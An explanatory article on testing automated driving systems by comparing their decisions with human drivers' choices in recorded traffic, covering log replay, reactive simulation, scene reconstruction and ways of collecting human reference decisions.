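# Validating autonomous driving decisions by comparing them with human drivers' choices on recorded real traffic

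## What is being compared, and why compare with human drivers?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and controls that drives a vehicle without a human at the wheel. Anyone who wants to put such a system on public roads has to show that it makes acceptable decisions in traffic. One way to gather evidence is to present the system with situations that a vehicle recorded on real roads and check whether it chooses what human drivers chose there, or would have chosen. The test endangers nobody, and engineers can repeat it after every change to the software.

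The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle whose decisions are being tested or, in a recording, the vehicle that carried the sensors. Its *log* consists of the stored sensor data, the vehicle's own motion and the tracked motion of the road users around it during the drive. A *scene* is a short stretch of recorded traffic, usually some seconds long, used as one test item.

### The van and the cyclist

The following scene and its numbers are invented. A road has one lane in each direction, with a broken centre line, and traffic keeps left. The ego vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 27 mph) and is 20 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second. A cyclist is riding beside the van, near the kerb, at the same speed as the van. A car is approaching in the other lane at 13 metres per second, 225 metres away. The ego vehicle can *follow* (brake to the van's speed and stay behind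 it), *overtake now* (pass the van and cyclist before the oncoming car arrives) or *stop* in its lane.

If the ego vehicle overtakes at a steady 12 metres per second, it gains 7 metres on the van every second. It has to gain about 42 metres: the 20-metre gap, 11 metres for the lengths of the two vehicles, and another 11 to avoid cutting in. That takes 6 seconds, during which the ego vehicle covers 72 metres and the oncoming car 78. When the ego vehicle is back in its lane, 75 of the original 225 metres between the two cars are left, and at a combined 25 metres per second they would meet 3 seconds later. Some drivers would probably accept that margin, but others would not, especially because the van's driver may swing out at any moment to give the cyclist next to the van more room.

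### What counts as a decision

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. In the van scene, sensing means finding the van, the cyclist and the oncoming car and estimating their speeds. Planning includes choosing among the three options, and acting is the steering and braking that follow. If the ego vehicle pulls out because its sensors missed the oncoming car, sensing has failed. If the software has the car's position and speed right but still pulls out with half a second to spare, the decision was bad.

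From outside, a failure to recognise a situation can look like a bad decision about it. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind patrol cars on a freeway while officers cleared debris. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo robotaxi came up to the stopped line and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. It hesitated, officers closed the gap, and it settled back among the waiting cars. A video of the manoeuvre cannot show whether the software failed to recognise the blockade or recognised it and chose badly. Comparing the car with the drivers who waited would flag the scene in either case, but somebody would still have to look inside the system to find the cause.

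How easily a system's decisions can be compared with a human driver's depends on how engineers built the system. *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Fernandez and Stiller) places a separate decision module between perception and path planning. On an open highway, the module picks one of five actions: keep going in the lane, slow down, speed up, change lane to the left or change lane to the right. Testers can tell from recordings of real traffic which of these actions a human driver took, so the two choices are directly comparable. Many newer systems are "end-to-end", which means that engineers train the whole chain from camera image to driving output around the final driving task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output may be steering commands, a planned path or a token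 that stands for an action. If the output is a path, the tester has to work out which manoeuvre it represents.

A *driving decision* is a choice between manoeuvres, not the exact path and speed used to carry one out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that driving instructors also speak in terms of manoeuvres, telling a pupil to overtake the car on the left rather than to drive 13.7 metres and then accelerate at 0.8 metres per second squared. Human-factors researchers call the choice of manoeuvre *tactical* behaviour and its execution *operational* behaviour.

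Mixing the two levels can hide the worst errors. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, give the example of a predicted path that scores well because it lies only a small sideways distance from the one a human drove, yet runs into a vehicle in the next lane. Conversely, two drivers who follow the van at 10 and 25 metres have made the same decision on different paths. Siebinga and colleagues therefore check the manoeuvre first and then its execution. When they used recorded highway traffic to test a model of human driving from an earlier automated-vehicle controller, only 40% of the model's predictions showed the correct manoeuvre.

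### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, the system receives a recorded situation and proposes an action, which the tester scores against a reference without carrying it out. If the human driver followed a van and the system proposes to overtake it, the next recorded images still show the back of the van, because the human stayed behind it. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls such tests inexpensive, reproducible, and useful for measuring how well a system fits logged driving or human preferences. They cannot measure how small errors build up or whether the system can recover from them.

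In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions take effect, so each one changes the situation it faces next. If it pulls out into the oncoming lane, it then has to deal with the approaching car. The test needs a real road or a simulator that can generate what the ego vehicle would sense from its new position. A simulator also needs a rule for moving the other road users. In *log replay*, they repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, so the oncoming car would not brake even for a vehicle directly in front of it. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulator benchmark, uses log replay. In a *reactive simulation*, the oncoming car would brake, though how realistically depends on the software that controls it.

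### The method in five steps

A vehicle with cameras and other sensors records its drives on public roads, and engineers cut scenes from the log. Most driving is uneventful, so they often search for the difficult parts. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public test set of 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long. They were selected for situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, such as construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in.

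Comparing a driving system with a human driver requires recreating the recorded situation for the system. For an open-loop test, this can be as simple as playing the stored camera images to the system up to the moment of decision. A closed-loop test needs a simulated copy of the road and its traffic. In *Validating SuperHuman Automated Driving Performance* (2020), Ajanovic, Klomp and colleagues modelled a 750-metre stretch of a street in Sarajevo with its three traffic lights, whose timings they took from a video. They filled the street with simulated cars at a set density and average speed rather than replaying the actual ones, reasoning that real traffic responds to what the ego vehicle does.

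The log already contains one human decision, that of the person who drove. *WOD-E2E* adds the judgement of expert raters, who score three possible 5-second paths per scene from 0 to 10. Ajanovic and colleagues had people drive the Sarajevo street several times in a simulator, at first as they normally would and then trying to save energy. Together, the choices or judgements collected for a scene form its *reference profile*. In an invented profile for the van scene, 14 of 20 drivers follow, 5 overtake now and 1 stops.

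The system makes its decision from the same scene the human driver faced, but it must not see what the driver did next. In the *WOD-E2E* test set, it receives 12 seconds of video, and the remaining 8 seconds are hidden.

In the simplest comparison, the tester counts the scenes in which the system's decision matches the reference profile. If 83 of 100 scenes match, the *agreement rate* is 83%. The tester therefore needs a rule for what counts as a match. Following the van agrees with most of the 20 drivers, while overtaking agrees with only a quarter of them, and it is unclear whether overtaking should count as a quarter of a match, a full match or none. *WOD-E2E* avoids this problem by giving a graded score for how closely the system's path matches those the raters preferred. Ajanovic and colleagues wanted to show that their software outperformed people, so they compared safety, efficiency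 and comfort instead of counting matches.

### Why people are the yardstick

For most driving decisions, nobody has written down a right answer that engineers could test a system against. Under *Using the road (159 to 203)* in the Highway Code, Britain's official guidance for road users, a driver behind the van should make sure that the road is "sufficiently clear ahead", leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, avoid forcing anyone to swerve or slow down, and not overtake if there is any doubt. These rules exclude many overtakes but do not settle whether 3 seconds is clear enough. The law of negligence leaves a similar gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that it requires "reasonable care", a term that is open to interpretation and whose meaning shifts with social norms and court decisions.

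Informed people can disagree about what a car should do in an everyday situation, even when a traffic rule seems to settle the question. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist who was riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line forbade crossing. Some specialists expected the car to stay behind, mostly because of the law and the risk of a collision. Several said it should overtake, because following would annoy other drivers, put stress on the cyclist and perhaps create new dangers. Only one, an expert in the legal side of automated driving, explicitly said it should follow. The interviewers had asked what would happen, and the specialists volunteered their opinions about what should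 happen, so these counts don't show how many held each view.

Police officers can also suspend the written rules on the spot. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company issued a recall in November 2026 over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, after California had barred them from its freeways. Most human drivers can respond to an officer's raised hand without consulting a rulebook, and a recording of them doing so shows how to handle a situation the rulebook doesn't cover.

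Counting crashes would be a more direct measure of safety, but serious ones are too rare to count before a system is in wide use. Ajanovic and colleagues put the distance between two fatal accidents at about 210 million kilometres. They note that only a large fleet could drive that far, but nobody should release a large fleet before validating it. A comparison on recorded traffic does not have to wait for rare events, because each scene yields a result every time somebody runs it.

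Other road users predict what a car will do from what cars usually do, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may misread one that behaves differently, which could at worst cause an accident. Even a cautious car can surprise people. If it stops dead behind the van, it hits nothing, but the driver behind has no reason to expect the stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) describes trials in which people met an automated vehicle at a merge, and one participant complained that it "didn't know what he wanted to do". Such remarks are anecdotal, but they fit the argument in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) that drivers rely on small courtesies and unspoken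 norms that no traffic law fully records. The industry also takes human driving seriously as a model. Waymo has built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its robotaxis avoid accidents, as Dent reported in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxi* (2026).

### Resemblance and safety

For these reasons, human choices are a sensible basis for comparison, but they are not necessarily correct. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark that takes its answers from the actions of real drivers, had to exclude accidental pedal and steering inputs, stops for no visible reason and illegal crossings of solid lines. One specialist whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed insisted that automated vehicles should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them.

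A system can also match human drivers for a poor reason. Suppose it follows the van, as 14 of the 20 invented drivers did. It may have weighed the margin and found it too small, or it may have missed the oncoming car and be following only because it follows every slow vehicle. In the second case, it will keep matching people until it meets a scene where following is wrong. Something similar has happened with nuScenes, an older collection of recorded drives. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which merely extending the vehicle's past motion, without any camera images, scored well.

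A decision that differs from the human driver's isn't necessarily dangerous. Guan and colleagues observe that a different path may be safer than the one the human took, and a safety margin too small for a person might be reasonable for a computer that reacts faster.

The comparison directly measures how often the system makes the same choice as human drivers in the recorded scenes. Concluding that the system is safe requires three further assumptions. First, the human choices were safe. Second, the system will keep choosing well when its own earlier actions, rather than a human's, have shaped the situation. Third, the recorded scenes are similar enough to the traffic the system will meet, including the rare situations in which people are killed. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the agreement rate is high.

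## How is recorded traffic replayed in a simulation?

To carry out a system's decision in the van scene, a simulator needs the position of every road user at every moment, the layout of the road and the state of any traffic lights. Engineers extract these from the recording in several steps, and each step can lose information the human driver used.

### From the recording to the simulator

Many recordings come from a vehicle with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Others come from drones. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) analyses drone footage of a straight urban road and lists similar collections from a highway, an intersection, a roundabout and a highway exit. A drone can record a pedestrian standing in front of the van, but it covers only the road below it. The ego vehicle's sensors travel with the traffic, but the van blocks their view.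 If they never detect the pedestrian, the simulated road ahead of the van will be empty when the system being tested pulls out.

One widely used collection is nuPlan, from the robotaxi developer Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. People did all the driving and were told to drive naturally and safely, because a system that learns from automated driving may copy its faults. The collection leaves out night and heavy rain, which would have made other road users harder to track, so a test built on nuPlan can't show how a system makes decisions at night.

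Tracking software draws a box around each road user in every frame and links the boxes over time into a *track*. Because the drive is already over, the software can use later frames to correct earlier ones, so the rebuilt scene is cleaner than a car's live view. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic detection errors, the score of one planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the path) fell from 0.67 to 0.64 out of 1. A box has a position, size, heading and speed, but it leaves out much of what people look at, such as eye contact, a cyclist's glance over the shoulder or a police officer's raised hand.

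Small errors in position become large errors in speed and acceleration. Suppose the software stores ten positions a second and places the van 10 centimetres too far forward in one of them. The van's apparent speed jumps from 5 to 6 metres per second and then drops to 4, which implies braking at 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a car can manage on a dry road. Engineers smooth the tracks to remove such spikes. If they smooth too much, they also flatten real emergency braking, which may be what the human driver was responding to. Errors can also remain after smoothing. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, warn of anomalies in NGSIM, a public collection of tracks that researchers extracted from video of American roads.

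The tracks then have to line up with a map of lanes, crossings and stop lines. If the alignment is off by half a metre, a car that stayed in its lane can appear to straddle the line. Karnchanachari and colleagues infer the state of traffic lights from the traffic. They count a light as green if vehicles are crossing the intersection in the direction it controls, and as red if vehicles are slowing down or waiting in front of it. This leaves lanes without traffic unlabelled, and a driver who runs a red light could make it look green.

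Next, someone chooses where the scene starts and ends. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset from Lyft's self-driving division with scenes that last 25 seconds, while a standard nuPlan simulation runs for 15 seconds. The starting point matters especially when the aim is to compare decisions. If the van scene starts after the human driver has begun to brake, the ego vehicle is already slowing down when the system takes over, so the human driver has already made part of the decision.

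Finally, engineers export the map, the signals and the tracks to a simulator, which places the ego vehicle at its recorded position and speed and gives the driving system control. In nuPlan, the system plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simplified model of the car calculates where it will be a tenth of a second later. This prevents a system from scoring well with a path that no real car could follow.

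### Four ways to run the scene

The designs differ in whether the system's action takes effect, how the other road users move and what the system receives as input.

| Design | Does the action take effect? | Other road users | Usual input to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each recorded moment | No | Move as recorded | Recorded images or tracks |
| Log replay | Yes | Move as recorded | Tracks |
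| Reactive simulation | Yes | Respond to the ego vehicle | Tracks |
| Neural reconstruction | Yes | Either of these | Images rendered from the ego vehicle's new position |

The original *nuPlan* proposal (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) planned three challenges, one in which the planner imitates the human driver without moving the car, one with log replay and one with reactive traffic. It also proposed checking whether the planner and the human made the same decisions at pedestrian crossings and at turns where the driver has to judge who goes first.

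*NAVSIM* (2024) presents a compromise between scoring recorded moments and log replay. The system receives real camera and lidar data up to the moment of decision and commits itself to a path for the next 4 seconds. The simulator then moves the ego vehicle along this path on a bird's-eye map, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. As the system gets no new information during those 4 seconds, nobody has to generate images from its new position. The score for each scene is

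NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and otherwise 1. DAC is 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1. EP is its progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the ego vehicle always keeps a minimum time to collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A system that follows the van safely and comfortably but makes only half the possible progress scores (2.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.79. The formula does not compare the system with the human driver, so a high score does not show that the two agreed. The first version also ignored traffic lights, but the later version includes them, as described in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026).

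An end-to-end system that drives from camera images cannot use tracks, and the recorded images no longer show the correct view once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Caesar and colleagues did not try to correct the images. Neural reconstruction can produce images for the new positions, for example by *3D Gaussian splatting*. Software fits a large number of soft-edged, coloured blobs in 3D space until they reproduce the recorded images from the recorded camera positions. It can then render the same blobs from a position where there was no camera. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* uses HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds scenes in this way. HUGSIM moves the ego vehicle according to the system's plan and lets the surrounding vehicles react, all in real time.

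*SimScale* (2025) uses synthetic camera views to train systems rather than to test them. The simulator pushes the ego vehicle off its recorded path, for instance so that it drifts across the lane or nearly collides, and pairs the new view with a path that corrects the error. Systems trained with reactive traffic needed fewer simulated scenes than those trained with replayed traffic and scored slightly better on a hard set of *NAVSIM* scenes (44.4 against 43.7 with one image network, and 46.7 against 45.6 with another). In the van scene, if no camera ever saw the road in front of the van, the software has to make it up when the ego vehicle pulls out.

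### A collision that log replay creates

The numbers in this example are again invented. This time the van scene starts two seconds earlier, when the ego vehicle is 34 metres behind the van. Another car is 12 metres behind the ego vehicle, and both are travelling at 12 metres per second. In the recording, the human driver holds this speed for two seconds and then brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, down to the van's speed of 5 metres per second. The driver behind starts braking one second later, at the same rate. The gap between the two cars shrinks from 12 metres to 5, without a collision.

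In the simulation, the system brakes as hard as the human did, but it starts immediately, two seconds earlier. The car behind repeats its recorded motion, so it doesn't begin to brake until three seconds into the scene. The table gives positions along the road in metres, measured from where the ego vehicle's rear bumper was at the start. The positions for the car behind are those of its front bumper.

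| Time | Ego vehicle, recorded | Ego vehicle, simulated | Car behind | Recorded gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | −12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 s | 12 | 10.25 | 0 | 12 | 10.25 |
| 2 s | 24 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 s | 34.25 | 22 | 24 | 10.25 | −2 |

After 2 seconds, the ego vehicle has slowed to the van's speed, and the car behind is 5 metres away and closing at 7 metres per second. That car hits the ego vehicle about 0.7 seconds later, before starting to brake.

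This collision is an artefact of the test method. The driver behind was responding to brake lights that came on 2 seconds into the scene. If they had come on at the start, the same driver with the same one-second delay would have ended up 5 metres behind the ego vehicle, as in the recording. The system also decided to follow the van, as the human did, so a tester who compared decisions would record a match, while one who counted crashes would record a failure.

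Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *SimNet* on a planner that had learned to drive by copying people. Log replay produced 60 rear collisions, compared with 2 when the other vehicles could react. Not all 60 were artefacts of replay. In some scenes the ego vehicle was only a little slower than the human had been, but in others it had failed to set off at a green light, which is a real fault.

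Reactive traffic also exposed a problem that log replay had hidden. The number of scenes in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, and Bergamini and colleagues found that it often would not set off at an intersection until the vehicles around it moved. In log replay, those vehicles always moved, because they were repeating what they had done around a human driver who set off. For a comparison of decisions, this is arguably worse than a false crash, because the recorded traffic reveals what the human did and the system gets credit for a decision it copied from the vehicles around it. The figure of 124 calls for some caution, since the simulated vehicles had learned from similar data and also tended to wait.

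### Is replay realistic enough to test decisions?

Ajanovic and colleagues object that replayed traffic may be realistic enough for testing perception but not for testing decisions. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 2,636 nuPlan scenes and replaced the human driver's path with a different but feasible one. With the other vehicles on their recorded paths, the ego vehicle was in a collision in 83.46% of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues had selected the scenes and paths to create conflicts, so the rate in an ordinary test would be lower. Even so, log replay is least accurate when the system's decision differs from the human's, which makes it much better for confirming agreement than for testing whether a different decision would have worked.

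One way to limit this problem is to keep the simulation short, so that other drivers have little time to respond. *NAVSIM* stops after 4 seconds. That does not prevent the false collision in the van example, which happens after 2.7 seconds. It is also too short to judge the 6-second overtake, because after 4 seconds the ego vehicle would still be in the wrong lane, with the oncoming car 125 metres away. To handle the car behind, *NAVSIM* does not count rear-end collisions against the ego vehicle. This removes the artefact, but a system that brakes hard for no reason also goes unpenalised for the rear-end collisions it causes.

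Another reply is to let the other vehicles react. The usual rule for this is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. In the version that Kujanpää and colleagues fitted to recorded drivers, a car's acceleration is

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which it is closing that gap. The preferred gap, s\*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in T seconds and an extra margin for closing in. The car's normal acceleration is a, and its comfortable braking is b. Suppose the car behind the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres, and the ego vehicle has just slowed to 10 metres per second. If v₀ is 15, s₀ is 2, T is 1, a is 1.5 and b is 2, the preferred gap is about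 21 metres and the car brakes at about 3.7 metres per second squared, which avoids the false collision.

IDM cars respond only to what is ahead of them, and in nuPlan they stay on the centre line of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded motion, because Karnchanachari and colleagues found them too hard to model. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes simulations in which a leading car braked in front of an IDM car. With the default settings, the two cars never collided, because the model keeps large gaps. Real drivers often follow more closely, so a system that brakes without reason may avoid a collision in the simulator but be hit on the road.

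Researchers have therefore trained models on recorded traffic to replace IDM. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this can reverse the ranking of the systems under test. On difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat PlanTF, which had learned from human driving, by 75 points to 60 when IDM controlled the surrounding cars, but lost by 67 to 73 when a learned model did. Karnchanachari and colleagues had already suspected that planners based on IDM have an unfair advantage in IDM traffic. Learned traffic might favour learned planners for the same reason, so the new ranking isn't necessarily right.

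Cars controlled by learned models don't always avoid the ego vehicle either. In the scenes that Zhang and colleagues had selected for conflict, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle under log replay. The best learned model reduced this to 0.14. When the same model also controlled the ego vehicle, the average fell to 0.01, since the model could coordinate all the vehicles' movements. A more realistic model can also be less responsive. The CTG model stayed closer to the recorded paths than the MTR model, but it caused about four times as many collisions when the ego vehicle behaved differently from the human driver.

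Small errors in simulated drivers can also build up. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, point out that a slight error in how a leading car varies its speed distorts the gaps behind it. After many steps, the simulation may greatly underestimate how often cars crash. People notice some of the larger errors. Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, had 30 people share a simulated highway with a car controlled by either a person or a driver model. The participants rated the model as less realistic than the human driver, although they could not reliably tell which was which. Half of them remarked that the model drove onto the shoulder or vanished when it failed to merge, which was partly due to technical problems.

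Simulating traffic with worse drivers can reveal more faults. In *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*, Li, Wu and colleagues simulated aggressive, drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and found up to 68% more failures than with conventional simulated traffic. But a human might also have crashed into some of those drivers, and recordings can't show whether one would have. Reactive simulation has this limitation in general, because once the traffic has changed in response to the system, the system is in a situation that the recorded driver never faced, so there is no recorded choice to compare with its own.

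Some simulators therefore keep as much of the recording as they can. In *LimSim* (2023), vehicles follow their recorded paths until the ego vehicle gets in their way. The simulator then controls them until the conflict is over and guides them back to their original paths. In a *LitSim* (2024) example from a recorded highway, the simulator similarly takes over a replayed car that would otherwise have hit an ego vehicle that changed lane in front of it. *scenario.center* (2024) also proposes replacing a replayed path with a driver model when there is a conflict. Waymo has used a related procedure to find out what would have happened if a safety operator had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that engineers first simulate the Waymo vehicle alone and add simulated responses from other road users only if needed. With these methods, somebody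 has to decide when a conflict begins, and until then a replayed car stays on its recorded path even if its driver would have responded earlier.

Testers can also choose scenes in which road users hardly affect one another. Ajanovic and colleagues rely on this for their street in Sarajevo, where simple simulated drivers stay in their lane and keep their distance. This leaves out merging, turning across oncoming traffic and overtaking the van, where a bad decision is most likely to force somebody else to react.

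### Checking a rebuilt scene

The most direct check is to make the simulated ego vehicle follow the recorded driver's path. In the van example, it should end up 13 metres behind the van and 5 metres ahead of the car behind. If it ends up 12 metres behind the van, the controller, the vehicle model or the tracks have introduced an error of 1 metre. That error hardly affects the decision to follow, but an error of 1 metre per second in the oncoming car's speed adds up to 6 metres during an overtake. Testers should therefore compare the error with the margin on which the decision depends.

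Researchers can also check a reconstruction by scoring the recorded path as if a system had planned it. A person drove that path on a real road without crashing, so a simulated crash points to a fault in the reconstruction. *NAVSIM* excludes any scene in which the human driver's path scores less than 0.8, mainly to remove those with badly placed bounding boxes. Bad driving can also lower the score, so the filter may discard scenes in which the human made a poor decision.

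This check reveals a weakness of IDM traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), a controller that followed the human path through nuPlan scenes scored 93.5 out of 100 in log replay but only 80.3 among IDM cars. Peng and colleagues found a similar gap on another set of scenes, where the score was 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among cars driven by their learned model. In one of their examples, an IDM car forces its way through an intersection, while the learned car gives way. Part of the higher score may come from vehicles that stayed on their recorded paths, since Peng and colleagues simulate only those that interact most with the ego vehicle.

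Log replay is almost guaranteed to do well on this check because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. Bergamini and colleagues therefore tested their simulated traffic in two ways. First, they kept the ego vehicle on its recorded path and found that the other vehicles were on average 3 metres from their true positions after 5 seconds. Then they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one, a situation the recorded driver had never encountered. The simulated driver avoided a collision in 97% of these scenes, whereas under log replay the moving car hit the stationary one every time.

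## How are human drivers' decisions collected?

To find out what people do in a scene, testers can take the original driver's decision from the log, run the system in a car without letting it control the car while a person drives, or have new drivers drive through the rebuilt scene in a simulator. Researchers also show people an image or video and ask them to judge the options. In *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), labellers mark each of ten possible actions as safe, unsafe or reasonable.

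### The recorded driver's choice

The recorded driver chose on a real road, with a full view of the traffic and a real risk of crashing. The recording already includes this choice, so testers don't have to collect it separately, but they get only one driver's choice per scene. In the invented van scene, 14 of 20 drivers followed the van, so there is a 30% chance that the recorded driver was one of the other six. If so, a system that followed the van would count as disagreeing with the human driver, although it agreed with most drivers.

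A log also records movements rather than decisions, so researchers have to infer the decisions. *DriveMA* (2026) does this mostly with fixed rules. The rules use the path the driver took next to assign one of four speed labels (stop, decelerate, keep or accelerate) and one of ten direction labels, such as a left lane change or a slight shift to the left. If the path alone does not determine the direction label, software picks from the labels that the rules still allow. Suppose a driver moves half a metre towards the centre line to look past the van, sees the oncoming car and moves back. The driver decided against overtaking, but a rule that uses only the path may record a slight shift to one side.

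*DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset on driving styles, indicates how often automatic labels are wrong. An auditor watched 240 one-minute clips alongside the car's recorded signals and, excluding 12 unsure cases, agreed with the label in 93% of them. Agreement was 100% for slowing down before a curve but only 84% for keeping a large gap, which is more a matter of opinion. If manoeuvre labels had the same overall error rate, a system that always chose as the driver did would still appear to disagree in about 7% of scenes.

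For the *DriveAction* benchmark, researchers at the carmaker Li Auto derive labels from how the driver operated the car. They reduce the driver's actions to a choice, such as whether to start a lane change and in which direction. They argue that labels added by annotators after a drive may not reflect what the driver intended at the time. Reviewers check the labels in several rounds. The benchmark contains 2,610 scenes, drawn from a collection that covers 148 Chinese cities.

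This filtering makes the labels a better standard for judging a system but a less faithful record of how people drive. A stop that looks unreasonable on video may have had a reason that the cameras missed, such as a child whom the driver glimpsed between parked cars. Deleting that scene would remove an example of good driving. If a system agrees with 90% of the remaining labels, that figure covers only legal decisions made for reasons a reviewer could see, and the system's agreement with all of the drivers' decisions may differ.

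Some reasons for a driver's decision have nothing to do with the traffic. For example, a driver about to turn off the road has no reason to overtake the van. *DriveAction* therefore gives the system under test the navigation instruction as well as the vehicle speeds and three images from just before the decision. In one example, a model chooses the correct lane when it has the instruction to turn right, but without the instruction it often makes a choice that doesn't fit the route. The log doesn't record other reasons, such as being late or having a carsick passenger.

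### Deciding silently while a person drives

A system can also make decisions in the car without controlling it. *Evaluation framework for decision making of autonomous driving vehicle* (2019), a patent from the Chinese technology company Baidu, describes a way to do this. Engineers switch off the planning and control modules, and a person drives. The sensors detect surrounding objects, and the decision module decides how to respond to each one. In the van scene, it might decide to follow the van and give way to the oncoming car. The log stores these decisions alongside the driver's control inputs. Software later finds the human decision that corresponds to a system decision, grades the human decision and compares the two. The system's grade depends on both the comparison and the human's grade, so matching a bad driver doesn't automatically earn the system a good grade.

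When the system runs during a human's drive, nobody has to rebuild the scene as they would to replay a log, because the system receives live sensor data as the person decides. Carmakers can also do this on a very large scale. In February 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted a letter in which Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that it tested features in "shadow mode" on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. The features ran in the background, and Tesla could compare them with "how drivers actually drive". For 2017, the company reported no tests in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

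Silent testing has the same drawback as other open-loop tests, which is that the person's action determines what happens next. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, applies the system's decisions to a virtual car that runs in parallel with the real one. Since the sensors are on the real car, software has to convert the positions of other road users to the virtual car's point of view. The sensor data fits the virtual car less well as the two cars move apart, so Wang replaces each virtual car with a new one after a limited time. The other drivers respond only to the real car, as they do in log replay. The real car may also be under automated control, but then the test compares two systems and collects no human decisions.

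*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) proposes using this method in customers' cars, with triggers that select critical scenes. This makes sense for finding dangerous behaviour, but to measure agreement, testers would also need a sample of uneventful scenes. For example, a system that follows a van most people would overtake may never set off a trigger.

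Carmakers also collect human decisions by letting the system drive and recording when a person takes over. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 recordings of takeovers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each covering the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after. About a third of the problems in the raw logs concerned lane changes, and slightly more concerned navigation. A takeover shows that the person rejected what the system was doing, but Ren and colleagues warn that drivers often intervene too late or unnecessarily.

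The researchers trained a driving system on these recordings and tested it in reconstructed scenes. When the system copied the recorded driving, its success rate rose from 70.87% to 75.30%. When the researchers shifted the human corrections to an earlier time and let a scoring model choose between them and variations of the system's own plans, the rate rose to 81.60%. The extra gain may come partly from those variations, so it doesn't measure how much harm the late reactions did. Still, a takeover is a poor record of what an attentive driver would have done from the beginning. Takeovers alone also can't give an agreement rate, because they leave out the scenes in which the person was content to let the system drive.

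### New drivers in the same scene

A simulator lets many people face the same scene, so testers can see how much their choices vary. Ajanovic and colleagues did this in 2019 with a simulation of a street in Sarajevo. The three traffic lights stood 188, 361 and 682 metres from the start and turned yellow after 12.7, 25.7 and 47.7 seconds. The 17 simulated cars had a target speed of 12 metres per second. To give everyone the same start, these cars stayed still until the participant crossed a trigger point at about 50 km/h. Participants sat in the body of a small car, facing a screen that covered 215 degrees of their view.

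Twenty-eight volunteers with driving licences took part, and 25 completed the study. After five minutes of practice, they drove the street three times as they normally would and three times trying to save energy. This produced 113 trajectories. Ajanovic and colleagues used the 103 in which the starting speed was within 10 km/h of the target. Of these, 55 came from normal driving and 48 from energy-saving driving.

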